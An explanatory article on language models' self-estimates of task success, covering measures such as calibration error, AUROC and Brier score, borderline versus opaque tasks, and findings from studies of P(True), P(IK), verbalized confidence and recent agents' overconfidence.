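# How well language models judge the difficulty of tasks for themselves, and why borderline tasks are the hardest to judge

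## What does it mean for a model to judge how hard a task is for itself?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece. People use these models to answer questions, solve mathematical problems and write software, and as agents that take many steps with tools such as a command line. No model succeeds at every task, but a user can ask a model to forecast how likely it is to get a particular task right. Its answer, such as "80%", is a self-estimate. Good self-estimates would help people decide which tasks to hand over, which results to check and when a stronger model is worth its price.

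One claim is that self-estimates are least reliable for tasks between easy and hard for the model. Whether this is true depends on what "hard" and "least reliable" mean, so we define both terms first.

### Difficulty relative to one model

A model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. The chance that one attempt succeeds is the success probability, p. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define p for a fixed agent and a fixed grader as the average score over every attempt the agent might make, where a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0. For a given task, p is fixed but generally unknown, so researchers estimate it with the pass rate, which is the number of successes in N attempts divided by N. The typical error of a pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For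 eight attempts at a task with p = 0.5, this is about 18 percentage points, so a pass rate from a handful of runs is only a rough estimate.

A task is hard for a model when p, its chance of success in a single attempt, is low. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task that is hard in one attempt may be much easier in several. With p = 0.3, one attempt usually fails, but five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. From here on, success means success in a single attempt.

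The model's settings can matter as much as the problem. Many models have a reasoning budget, a limit on how much they may write out before they answer. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra the same 30 problems from AIME 2026, an American high-school mathematics competition, ten times at each setting. The model succeeded in 7.3% of its attempts with no reasoning and 97.0% at the highest setting they tried. The 22 successes with no reasoning mean that it solved at most four problems in half or more of its attempts, and the nine failures at the highest setting mean that it failed at most one problem that often. So at least 25 of the 30 problems went from mostly failed to mostly solved, with the same model and the same wording.

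Tools have a similar effect. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, at low effort, the smaller model solved 37.1% of AIME 2025 problems without tools and 57.5% with them. With tools and high effort, it solved 98.7%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the same two changes raised its score only from 4.2% to 17.3%, so some tasks stay hard at every setting. More reasoning also doesn't help on every task. Sun and colleagues found five science questions that a model called Inkling had solved at low effort but failed all four times at medium effort, though they warn that chance alone can produce such reversals.

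How hard a task is also depends on the information the model has. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models the same medical case with different parts of the record, and defined a separate success probability for each version. A patient who has been tired for two months may be a hard case from the history alone but an easy one with blood test results.

### For people, for the model, or for one answer

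"How hard is this?" can mean three different things.

A task's difficulty can mean how hard it is for people. Test designers measure this from test-takers' results, and Lugoloobi and colleagues used a set of about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty scores from real students. Such scores are an uncertain guide to how hard a task is for a model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) notes that tasks difficult for people can be easy for a model, and that models may struggle with things people find mundane.

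A task's difficulty can mean how hard it is for this model with these settings, which is what p measures and what a self-estimate should address. A model might give decent self-estimates without any knowledge of itself, because problems that look hard often are. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, and conceded that a model could be learning how hard a question is in general.

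A model can also judge whether a particular answer it has already given is right. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish this from the model's overall chance of getting the question right. An estimator can be good at judging one and poor at judging the other. Suppose a model gets a sum right in three attempts out of ten. The ideal estimate of its ability on that sum is 30%, whichever answer it produces, while the ideal estimate for a particular answer is 100% or 0%, because that answer is either right or wrong.

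### Before, during and after

How much information a model has when it estimates a task's difficulty depends on when it makes the estimate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) call an estimate in-advance if the model gives it before attempting the task, and after-the-fact if the model gives it after producing an answer. On long tasks, they also collected mid-task estimates by asking the model after every tool call.

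In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) define the stages by the information available at each. They had one copy of a model repair software and another copy of the same model estimate the chance of success. Before the repair began, the estimating copy had the task description and could read the code but not run or change it. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it had the record of the work so far. Afterwards, it had the finished repair. In their opening example, the estimates were 72%, 78% and 92%, but the repair failed. That one failure doesn't show that the 92% estimate was wrong, since eight in a hundred such tasks should fail, so estimates have to be judged over many tasks.

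The same stages apply outside text and code. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts before and during simulated household robot tasks, and a final review of what the robot had achieved.

Reasoning models can solve a short task in hidden text before estimating their chance of success, so the estimate is no longer made in advance. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for short coding tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and leading models on command-line tasks, showed each model only the instructions, averaged five estimates per task, and measured success in separate repeated attempts. Both studies use verbalized confidence, which is a number the model writes out. Researchers can also use the probabilities a model assigns to its next word, or train a probe, a small classifier that estimates the chance of success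 from the model's internal activations.

### Two kinds of borderline task

The easy-hard boundary is the region where p, the model's chance of success, is near one half or near whatever threshold a decision uses. Someone who delegates only tasks with at least a 90% chance of success has a boundary at 90%. "Borderline" can describe two different situations, so it helps to label them.

A *variable* task is borderline in the strict sense: its p is near one half, and the same model solves it in one run and fails it in the next. An *opaque* task has a stable outcome that is hard to predict. For example, two software bugs may have nearly identical descriptions, but one depends on a library function the model happens to handle correctly. The model always fixes that bug and never fixes the other. An estimator that can't tell the two apart can reasonably answer 50% for both, although neither has a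 p near one half. More insight into the model would remove the uncertainty about an opaque task, but not about a variable one.

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model always fails the same questions or gets each question right only on some runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes a model that gives the same answers on every run and is right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions. If p is the model's chance of getting a question right, the total variance of the outcomes equals the variance of p between questions plus the average of p(1 − p), the variance between runs on a single question. At a score of 50%, the total is 0.25. In Wang's example, all of that variance is between questions. If the model instead had a 50% chance on every question, all of it would be between runs, and the expected score would still be 50%. Milletarì and Kundu give an example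 with two tasks. An agent that faces a task with p = 0.2 three quarters of the time and a task with p = 0.8 the rest of the time succeeds on 35% of its attempts, though neither task has a p of 0.35.

Real benchmarks mix tasks that a model solves consistently or not at all with tasks that it solves only some of the time. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on video-game logic, three models attempted each task three times, and between 26% and 36% of tasks were solved in some attempts but not all. This is only a rough count of variable tasks. A task with a 90% chance of success on each attempt gives mixed results in three attempts 27% of the time, and one with a 50% chance gives uniform results 25% of the time. Outcomes can also vary at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove deliberate randomness. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran a web-development model twice at that setting, and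 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Some of those tasks may still be within its ability, because a task with a 10% chance of success goes unsolved through eight runs 43% of the time.

### Scoring ten estimates

The standard measures are easiest to follow with a small invented example. A model estimates its chance of success on each of ten tasks, then attempts each task once. Because the example is invented, we know the true success probabilities.

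| Task | Self-estimate | Outcome | True p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | success | 1 |
| B | 90% | success | 1 |
| C | 90% | success | 1 |
| D | 90% | success | 1 |
| E | 80% | success | 1 |
| F | 80% | success | 0.5 |
| G | 80% | failure | 0.5 |
| H | 80% | failure | 0 |
| I | 60% | success | 1 |
| J | 60% | failure | 0 |

Tasks F and G are variable. Tasks I and J are opaque because the model estimated a 60% chance of solving each, but it always solves one and never the other.

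*Overconfidence* is the mean estimate minus the success rate. The estimates average 80% and seven of ten attempts succeeded, so overconfidence is 10 percentage points.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates, so about 80% of the tasks given an 80% estimate should succeed. Here all four tasks in the 90% group succeeded, a gap of 10 points. Two of the four tasks in the 80% group succeeded, a gap of 30 points, as did one of the two in the 60% group, a gap of 10 points. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the tasks: 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. It is larger than the overconfidence because it ignores the direction of each gap. The estimates in the 90% group were too low, which reduces the overconfidence but adds to the ECE. Michael and colleagues therefore report both.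 They grouped estimates into ten equal ranges plus a separate group for estimates of exactly 100%, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten groups. Because the grouping affects the result, ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher estimates to tasks the model succeeds at than to tasks it fails. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The seven successes and three failures in the table make 21 pairs. A to D each have higher estimates than all three failures, which gives 12 points in total. E and F each tie with G and H and are higher than J, which gives 2 points each. I ties with J and is lower than G and H, which gives half a point. The total is 16.5 out of 21, or 0.79,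 where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so halving every estimate in the table would leave it at 0.79 even though the model would then look badly underconfident.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. A to D contribute 0.01 each, E and F 0.04 each, G and H 0.64 each, I 0.16 and J 0.36. The sum is 1.92, so the mean over the ten tasks is 0.192. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Yang, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected Brier score equals the mean squared difference between the estimate and p, plus the mean of p(1 − p). In the table these are 0.142 and 0.050. Only the 0.142 reflects poor estimates, because the 0.050 comes from F and G, whose outcomes no one could have known in advance.

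Two other estimators make useful comparisons, one that answers 70% for every task and one that gives the true p:

| Estimator | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.192 | 0.79 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| True p | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.98 |

The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among tasks. Someone with time for only four of the ten tasks would use the model's estimates to choose A to D and get four successes. If every estimate were 70%, they would have to pick at random and could expect 2.8 successes. Li and colleagues similarly prove that, for their medical cases, an estimator that gives every version of a case that case's average success rate is perfectly calibrated but captures none of the changes in success rate that come from added evidence.

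### Three senses of "least reliable"

The claim that self-estimates are least reliable near the easy-hard boundary can now take three forms.

The claim that borderline tasks are the hardest to judge may be about *noise*, *error* or *bias*. Borderline tasks are those where p, the model's probability of success, is near 0.5. If the claim is about noise, it means that single outcomes are hardest to predict for these tasks. The variance p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0 or 1. If it is about error, it means that the model's estimates of p are furthest from p for these tasks. If it is about bias, it means that the estimates lean most strongly in one direction. Error and bias differ because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a model estimates 20% for one task and 80% for another, and p is 0.5 for both, each estimate is off by 30 percentage points but the bias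 is zero.

Sorted by true p, the ten invented tasks give this picture:

| Tasks | Noise, p(1 − p) | Mean error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved (A–E, I) | 0 | 17 points | 17 points too low |
| Variable (F, G) | 0.25 | 30 points | 30 points too high |
| Never solved (H, J) | 0 | 70 points | 70 points too high |

In this example, the claim holds for noise but fails for error and bias, which are both largest on the tasks the model never solves. The last column also shows overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Different estimates for the same ten tasks could have put the largest error on F and G, but the noise would be the same because it depends only on p.

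## What did the first experiments with language models find?

Two papers from 2022 introduced many of the methods researchers still use to get self-estimates. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, took estimates from a model's internal probabilities and from an extra output trained for the purpose. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write out its confidence in its own answers.

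Newer models have surpassed the ones in both papers. The largest model that Kadavath and colleagues tested had 52 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It solved few of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, more than half of the time. By 2025, researchers treated GSM8K as "saturated" and blamed faulty labels for the remaining errors, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025). In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the best scores on every major benchmark rose steadily from 2020 to 2025. The GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues used is no longer available; OpenAI scheduled its withdrawal for 4 January 2024 (*GPT-4 API general availability*). The 2022 figures are therefore weak evidence of how well current models judge themselves, but the methods and their weaknesses still matter.

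In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied a chatbot that answered 4.8% of trivia questions correctly but sounded confident on 29% of them. They trained a separate predictor to estimate the probability that each answer was right, and used it to set how confident the reply sounded. The share of confident replies that were correct rose from 14% to 39%. A predictor that used only the question did almost as well as one that also used the answer. The predictors' calibration errors were small, but the chatbot failed so often that estimating a 5% chance of success for every question would also have been well calibrated.

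### Choosing among given answers

Self-estimates are easiest to get from multiple-choice questions, because the model's ordinary probabilities already supply them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. If a prompt lists the options as (A), (B) and (C) and ends with "Answer:", the probability of each letter serves as an estimate of the chance that its option is right. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and found that the largest model was well calibrated. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and also improved when the prompt included five solved examples.

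The first experiments found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks, so the models were not generally worse calibrated on harder tasks. This doesn't show whether individual borderline questions are harder to judge, because a task with 50% accuracy can contain questions of every difficulty.

Calibration depended heavily on the format of the question. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen answer in full, and when "none of the above" replaced the last option. Even after seeing examples, the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely. To choose it, a model has to judge whether each of the other answers is right, whereas it can choose among ordinary options just by comparing them.

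The researchers therefore showed the model one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. Each multiple-choice question supplied two items, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer picked at random. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except when it put the chance that an answer was true close to 0% or 100%. In those cases it was overconfident, meaning it was wrong more often than it predicted.

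This result shows which of the model's estimates to trust, but it doesn't show which tasks are hardest to judge. The researchers grouped the items by the model's estimate rather than by its chance of success. Each proposed answer was also either right or wrong, and none came from the model itself. So the finding that middling estimates were accurate and extreme ones were not doesn't contradict the claim that self-estimates are worst near the boundary between easy and hard tasks.

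Most of these experiments used models trained only to predict text. Companies usually train their models further on human feedback, and one such model was very poorly calibrated in a quick test. Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by adjusting the temperature. A model computes a raw score for each option before converting the scores into probabilities, and dividing the scores by a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. They used a temperature of 2.5, which, with two options, turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71% but leaves 50% unchanged. The same temperature worked on three sets of questions, though they warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature couldn't fix.

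### Judging its own answers

Most questions don't come with a list of options. For these, Kadavath and colleagues had the model write an answer, then showed it the question with that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. *P(True)* is the probability that the model gives to "true". The model makes this estimate after answering, and it applies only to that answer.

They tried this on trivia questions from TriviaQA, arithmetic, GSM8K, short programming tasks, and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. With a single fixed prompt for all tasks, the largest model's P(True) was noticeably higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it was poorly calibrated. Typical answers received an estimate near 50%, and almost all the arithmetic answers received more than 50%, including the wrong ones. Putting 20 solved examples of the same kind of task in the prompt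 made the estimates reasonably well calibrated, but did less to improve how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

Judging its own answers was harder for a model than judging answers from a multiple-choice test. Kadavath and colleagues suggested that a model's own answers may lie near its "decision boundary", the line between answers it would rate true and answers it would rate false. A wrong option picked at random is often absurd, such as Barack Obama as the first president of the United States, whereas a wrong answer the model wrote is one it already treated as fairly plausible. The researchers also offered a simpler explanation, that the model may just be overconfident about its own answers.

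They pointed to the estimates near 50% as one sign of this effect. Another was that when models of different sizes judged each other's answers, those from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the judge's size. This fits the suggestion, but small models may also make more obvious mistakes, which would be easier to spot wherever the judge's decision boundary lay.

An answer is at the decision boundary when its P(True) is 50%, and a question is at the easy-hard boundary when its pass rate, p, is one half. The two boundaries are probably related. If a model names Thomas Jefferson as the third president half of the time and James Monroe the other half, the question is borderline, and the model may well give both answers a P(True) near 50%. But a model could also give Jefferson a P(True) of 50% while answering Jefferson every time, so that the answer is at the decision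 boundary even though the model always solves the question. The experiment did not sort questions by pass rate, so it can't show how often the two boundaries coincide.

#### Showing the model several attempts

P(True) improved when the model could see more of its own attempts. The researchers sampled five answers to a question and showed the model all five before asking whether one of them was correct. In their example, the model had to judge the answer Monroe for the third US president after seeing Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. The list shows the model that Jefferson came up twice and that the answers disagree, which suggests that a randomly chosen one is quite likely to be wrong.

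This helped significantly on all tasks with short answers, but less on GSM8K and programming. Long answers are harder to compare, since two correct programs can look quite different. Kadavath and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to predict success from how varied 200 sampled answers were. For programming tasks, variety became a less useful predictor as models grew, because larger models often wrote diverse correct programs. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) later found a similar benefit for verbalized confidence, which was better calibrated when the model considered more possible answers.

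Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Brier scores can hide this improvement because a small model that fails nearly every programming task can get an excellent score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero. Its estimates are accurate only because the tasks are far beyond it. P(True) is still useful with newer models. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) reports that P(True) detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84.

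### Predicting success from the question alone

P(True) needs an answer to judge. To get an in-advance estimate, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The training worked as follows:

1. They gave the model a TriviaQA question, preceded by ten solved examples, and sampled 30 answers at temperature 1, a setting that leaves the model's usual randomness in place.
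2. They marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a list of accepted answers.
3. They turned the marks into training examples. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and ten copies with the label "I don't know".
4. They added a new output to the model, called a value head, which produces a single probability and is separate from the output that predicts the next piece of text.
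5. They trained the whole model, including the new head, to predict the labels. The head gave its estimate at the end of the question, before the model had written any answer.

The repeated copies act as a *soft label*, a target between 0 and 1. If the head gives the question in step 3 a probability q, the training penalty over its 30 copies is −20 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 2/3, the question's pass rate, so the head learns to estimate p without a separate label of 67%. The targets are somewhat noisy, since a pass rate from 30 answers has a typical error of about 9 percentage points when p is one half.

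The researchers also tried having the model state its confidence in words, as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. They had hoped this would work well on new kinds of tasks when the prompt included examples, but early tests showed no major gains and they kept the value head. Sampling repeated answers to measure P(IK) is still common. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) samples 20 answers per question, and *No Answer Needed* (2025) replaces the value head with a simple probe.

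A high P(IK) doesn't always mean that a model knows something. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100, meaning one that is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Since 74 of the 100 integers are composite, a model that picks at random will pass about 75% of the time. An estimate of 75% would correctly predict how often the model succeeds, but it would be a misleading measure of what the model knows. The same problem arises at the easy-hard boundary, because a model that guesses on a true-or-false question has a p of one half.

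#### Results on familiar and new tasks

The largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. Generalizing from trivia to other tasks was a harder test. The table compares a model trained only on TriviaQA with one trained on TriviaQA, LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python programming. Neither was trained on GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trivia training only | AUROC, four-task training | Brier score, trivia training only | Brier score, four-task training |
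|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could predict which arithmetic problems it would solve. Its AUROC of 0.928 was higher than on trivia, but its Brier score was mediocre because the probabilities were poorly calibrated. The model did much worse on LAMBADA, where it gave low estimates to nearly all questions, including many it could answer. Its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Training on LAMBADA questions improved the score to 0.108.

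GSM8K is the best test of the broader training, because it was new to both models. AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752, so some of what the model learned from the other tasks carried over. The Brier scores are less informative, because the model failed most GSM8K problems and would score well by giving low estimates for all of them.

The model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident on new tasks, whereas Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence in every model they tested in 2025. Broader training changed the error on the same GSM8K problems from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence. So the bias on these hard problems depended on how the researchers had trained the estimator, not just on the difficulty of the task.

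The scoring also makes borderline questions look badly judged even when the estimates of p are perfect. To compute both measures, Kadavath and colleagues counted a question as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right, and as unknown otherwise. A question with 16 right answers counted as 1, and a question with 14 counted as 0. An estimator that gave the exact pass rates, 53% and 47%, would have a squared error of 0.22 on each question, almost as bad as the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

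#### Extra information and self-knowledge

P(IK) also changed when the researchers added information to the question. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. It gave 78% when they placed a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across many trivia questions, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more.

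Hints for GSM8K problems also raised the estimate, and longer hints generally raised it more. Misleading hints, taken from the model's own failed solutions, raised it less than correct hints did. Hints for a different problem lowered it. The models had never trained on questions with articles or hints, so their estimates depended on more than a memorised list of difficult subjects.

The models' estimates could still have reflected how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models of roughly equal ability that had trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the 650 questions that only it got right and 41% on the 826 that only model B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that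 only model A got right. Each model's estimates contained some information about its own abilities, but the differences were only five to seven percentage points. The averages were also near 50%, as one would expect if many of the questions were borderline, though averages alone can't confirm that.

In a further test, the researchers trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. Model A had no advantage in predicting its own successes, since both models reached an AUROC of 0.863. Model B had a small advantage in predicting its own, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with model A's 0.846.

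### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

A value head requires access to the model's internals. Lin and colleagues wanted estimates that a model could give in ordinary language, so they trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer ("verbalized confidence"). Another reason was that a model's probability for its own answer is spread over every way of wording it, so a correct answer with many possible wordings can have a low probability.

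*CalibratedMath* is a set of 21 arithmetic tasks, such as addition, rounding, division and naming a prime number, each divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the way the numbers are written. GPT-3 was trained on addition and subtraction problems, along with related tasks such as rounding, and then tested on two new sets. *Multiply-divide* was somewhat harder than the training set, while *Multi-answer* was much easier and contained questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any number smaller than 100".

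#### One label for a whole sub-task

Lin and colleagues needed examples of good confidence statements to train GPT-3 on. They gave it 100 questions from each sub-task and labeled every question with GPT-3's accuracy on the whole sub-task. If GPT-3 got 30 of the 100 right, all 100 received a confidence of 30%, whether or not it had answered them correctly.

They acknowledged that this could produce poor labels. The label measures how hard a type of problem is for GPT-3, rather than how hard the particular problem is, which is what p measures. For example, GPT-3 failed most multiplications of two-digit numbers, so the answer to 10 × 10 might get a low confidence label although the problem is easy.

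This matters most for labels near 50%. GPT-3 always chose the most likely next piece of text, so its answer to a given question would hardly vary. A sub-task with 50% accuracy was therefore mainly a mix of questions it would always get right and questions it would always get wrong, which are opaque tasks rather than variable ones. If GPT-3 had learned to tell the two kinds apart and given 100% for the first and 0% for the second, the training would have penalised it for not saying 50%.

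The conflict showed up after about 2,700 training examples, when GPT-3's estimates kept moving closer to the sub-task labels but stopped getting better at predicting individual answers. The researchers ended the training at that point.

#### Where the method won and lost

Lin and colleagues compared the stated percentages with three alternatives. The *answer probability* is the probability that GPT-3 gave to its own answer, without any further training. The *trained true/false probability* is similar to P(True), except that GPT-3 trained on whether each individual answer was right. The *constant* is one fixed estimate for every question, chosen to score best on the training set. Lower scores are better:

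| Method | Multi-answer: Brier / calibration error | Multiply-divide: Brier / calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Answer probability | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| Trained true/false probability | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

On Multi-answer, the stated percentages were clearly best. The answer probability did badly there because it was far too low. For example, when GPT-3 is asked for any number below 100 and answers "37", its probability is split among 37 and dozens of other correct answers. On Multiply-divide, the stated percentages did worse than all three alternatives on both measures, although their Brier score was only slightly worse than the constant's.

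The constant's scores also allow a comparison between the stated percentages and the success rates alone. For a constant estimate c and a success rate a, the Brier score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a) and the calibration error is the difference between c and a. The scores in the table imply a constant of about 26%, and success rates of about 58% on Multi-answer and 18% on Multiply-divide. Using each task's success rate as the estimate for all its questions would give Brier scores of 0.244 and 0.146. The stated percentages did modestly better than this on Multi-answer but worse on Multiply-divide, where their poor calibration outweighed any success in telling easier questions from harder ones.

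A second version used five labels instead of percentages. Lin and colleagues tried labels from "lowest" to "highest", but arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better. This version had Brier scores of 0.290 on Multi-answer and 0.127 on Multiply-divide. It beat the constant on both sets, but still lost to the two probability-based methods on Multiply-divide. The researchers described the two versions as performing similarly, although the percentage version did not beat the constant on Multiply-divide.

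They also checked whether GPT-3 had only learned that long numbers and certain operations are difficult. A simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format scored 0.297 on Multi-answer and 0.177 on Multiply-divide. The version with five labels did better on both, but by less than 0.01 on Multi-answer. Surface features could therefore account for much of the result on Multi-answer, but less of it on Multiply-divide.

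With 50 examples in the prompt and no further training, GPT-3's calibration was close to that of the model trained on thousands of examples, provided that the researchers averaged its five most likely confidence values. Lin and colleagues took this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had internal information about its chance of being right and only had to learn to express it.

The trained GPT-3 seemed to give only percentages that had appeared in its training examples, so the choice of training problems still limited the confidence levels it could express. When Lin and colleagues trained it on Multiply-divide instead, where labels above 50% were rare, its Brier score on the much easier Multi-answer questions worsened from 0.220 to 0.363. They had used supervised learning, in which a model copies labelled examples, because it was easy to set up, but they considered it less principled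 than rewarding a model for accurate estimates of its individual answers, an approach used in later training methods.

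## How well do today's models predict whether they will succeed?

Models from 2025 and 2026 will estimate their probability of success when asked. In most tests, they predict more successes than they achieve. They usually give higher estimates for tasks they go on to solve than for tasks they fail, but the difference is often small.

### Forecasts before the attempt

Barkan and colleagues ran their first experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve each task and, separately, had it attempt the task. The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

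All the models overestimated their success rates, and most distinguished successes from failures better than chance. The researchers ranked the models in each family by ability, measured by average score on four tests of coding and knowledge. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in ability, and AUROC appeared to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, however, so they had more room to improve.

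Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off, so the estimates are quick guesses, and a model allowed to reason about a task's difficulty might do better. Each estimate was also compared with only one outcome, so chance may account for some of the weak discrimination.

Repeated attempts reduce that problem. *Blind Spots* compared each model's average estimate for a task with the results of up to 32 attempts, and with 32 attempts the typical error of a pass rate is at most 9 percentage points. Two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, have about 9 billion parameters and can run on a consumer device. The third, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion and is among the strongest models whose weights anyone can download. They worked on TBLite, a set of 100 command-line tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89. The mean estimates in this table are the success rates plus the overconfidence that the study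 reports:

| Model | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: mean estimate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, mainly because it succeeded more often. On TBLite, the models' success rates differ by up to 31 points, but their mean estimates differ by only 9. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. That training raised the success rate by 13 points, but Tmax-9B's mean estimate was slightly lower than Qwen3.5-9B's.

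Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated that they had an 88% chance of solving a task called token-auth-websocket, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, mlflow-register, the estimates did reflect the difference between the models. Qwen3.5-9B estimated 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times.

The models' forecasts on TBLite had Brier scores of 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had instead given its average success rate as the estimate for every task, the scores would have been about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24, which is better in every case, though only narrowly for GLM-5.2.

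#### Unsolved mathematics

The gap between forecast and result was much larger on problems that nobody had solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, which applies differential equations to curved spaces. They asked the model to list 100 conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each. After they removed those that were already solved or had faulty wording, 87 remained. The model's estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine (10%).

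The estimates still helped to rank the problems. The model solved 3 of the 61 conjectures it rated below 70%, and 6 of the 26 it rated at 70% or more. The AUROC was 0.71, but this figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes, and some of the solutions came in groups that used the same argument. When the model was wrong, it had often found a plausible way to reduce the conjecture to a simpler problem and treated that as nearly a proof. It gave its one estimate of 90% to a conjecture that it reduced to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove.

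Choosing problems by the model's own estimates probably adds to the overconfidence. If some estimates are too high and others too low, the problems rated above 50% will include a disproportionate number that the model overrated. Khaitan and colleagues also didn't give each conjecture the same amount of work, so the 10% isn't a success rate for one standard attempt.

#### Forecasts of running time

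Coding agents also tend to overestimate how long a task will take them. On tasks they completed successfully, Claude Fable 5 predicted about 3 times the actual duration and GPT-5.6 Sol about 10 times. The overestimates were largest for short tasks.

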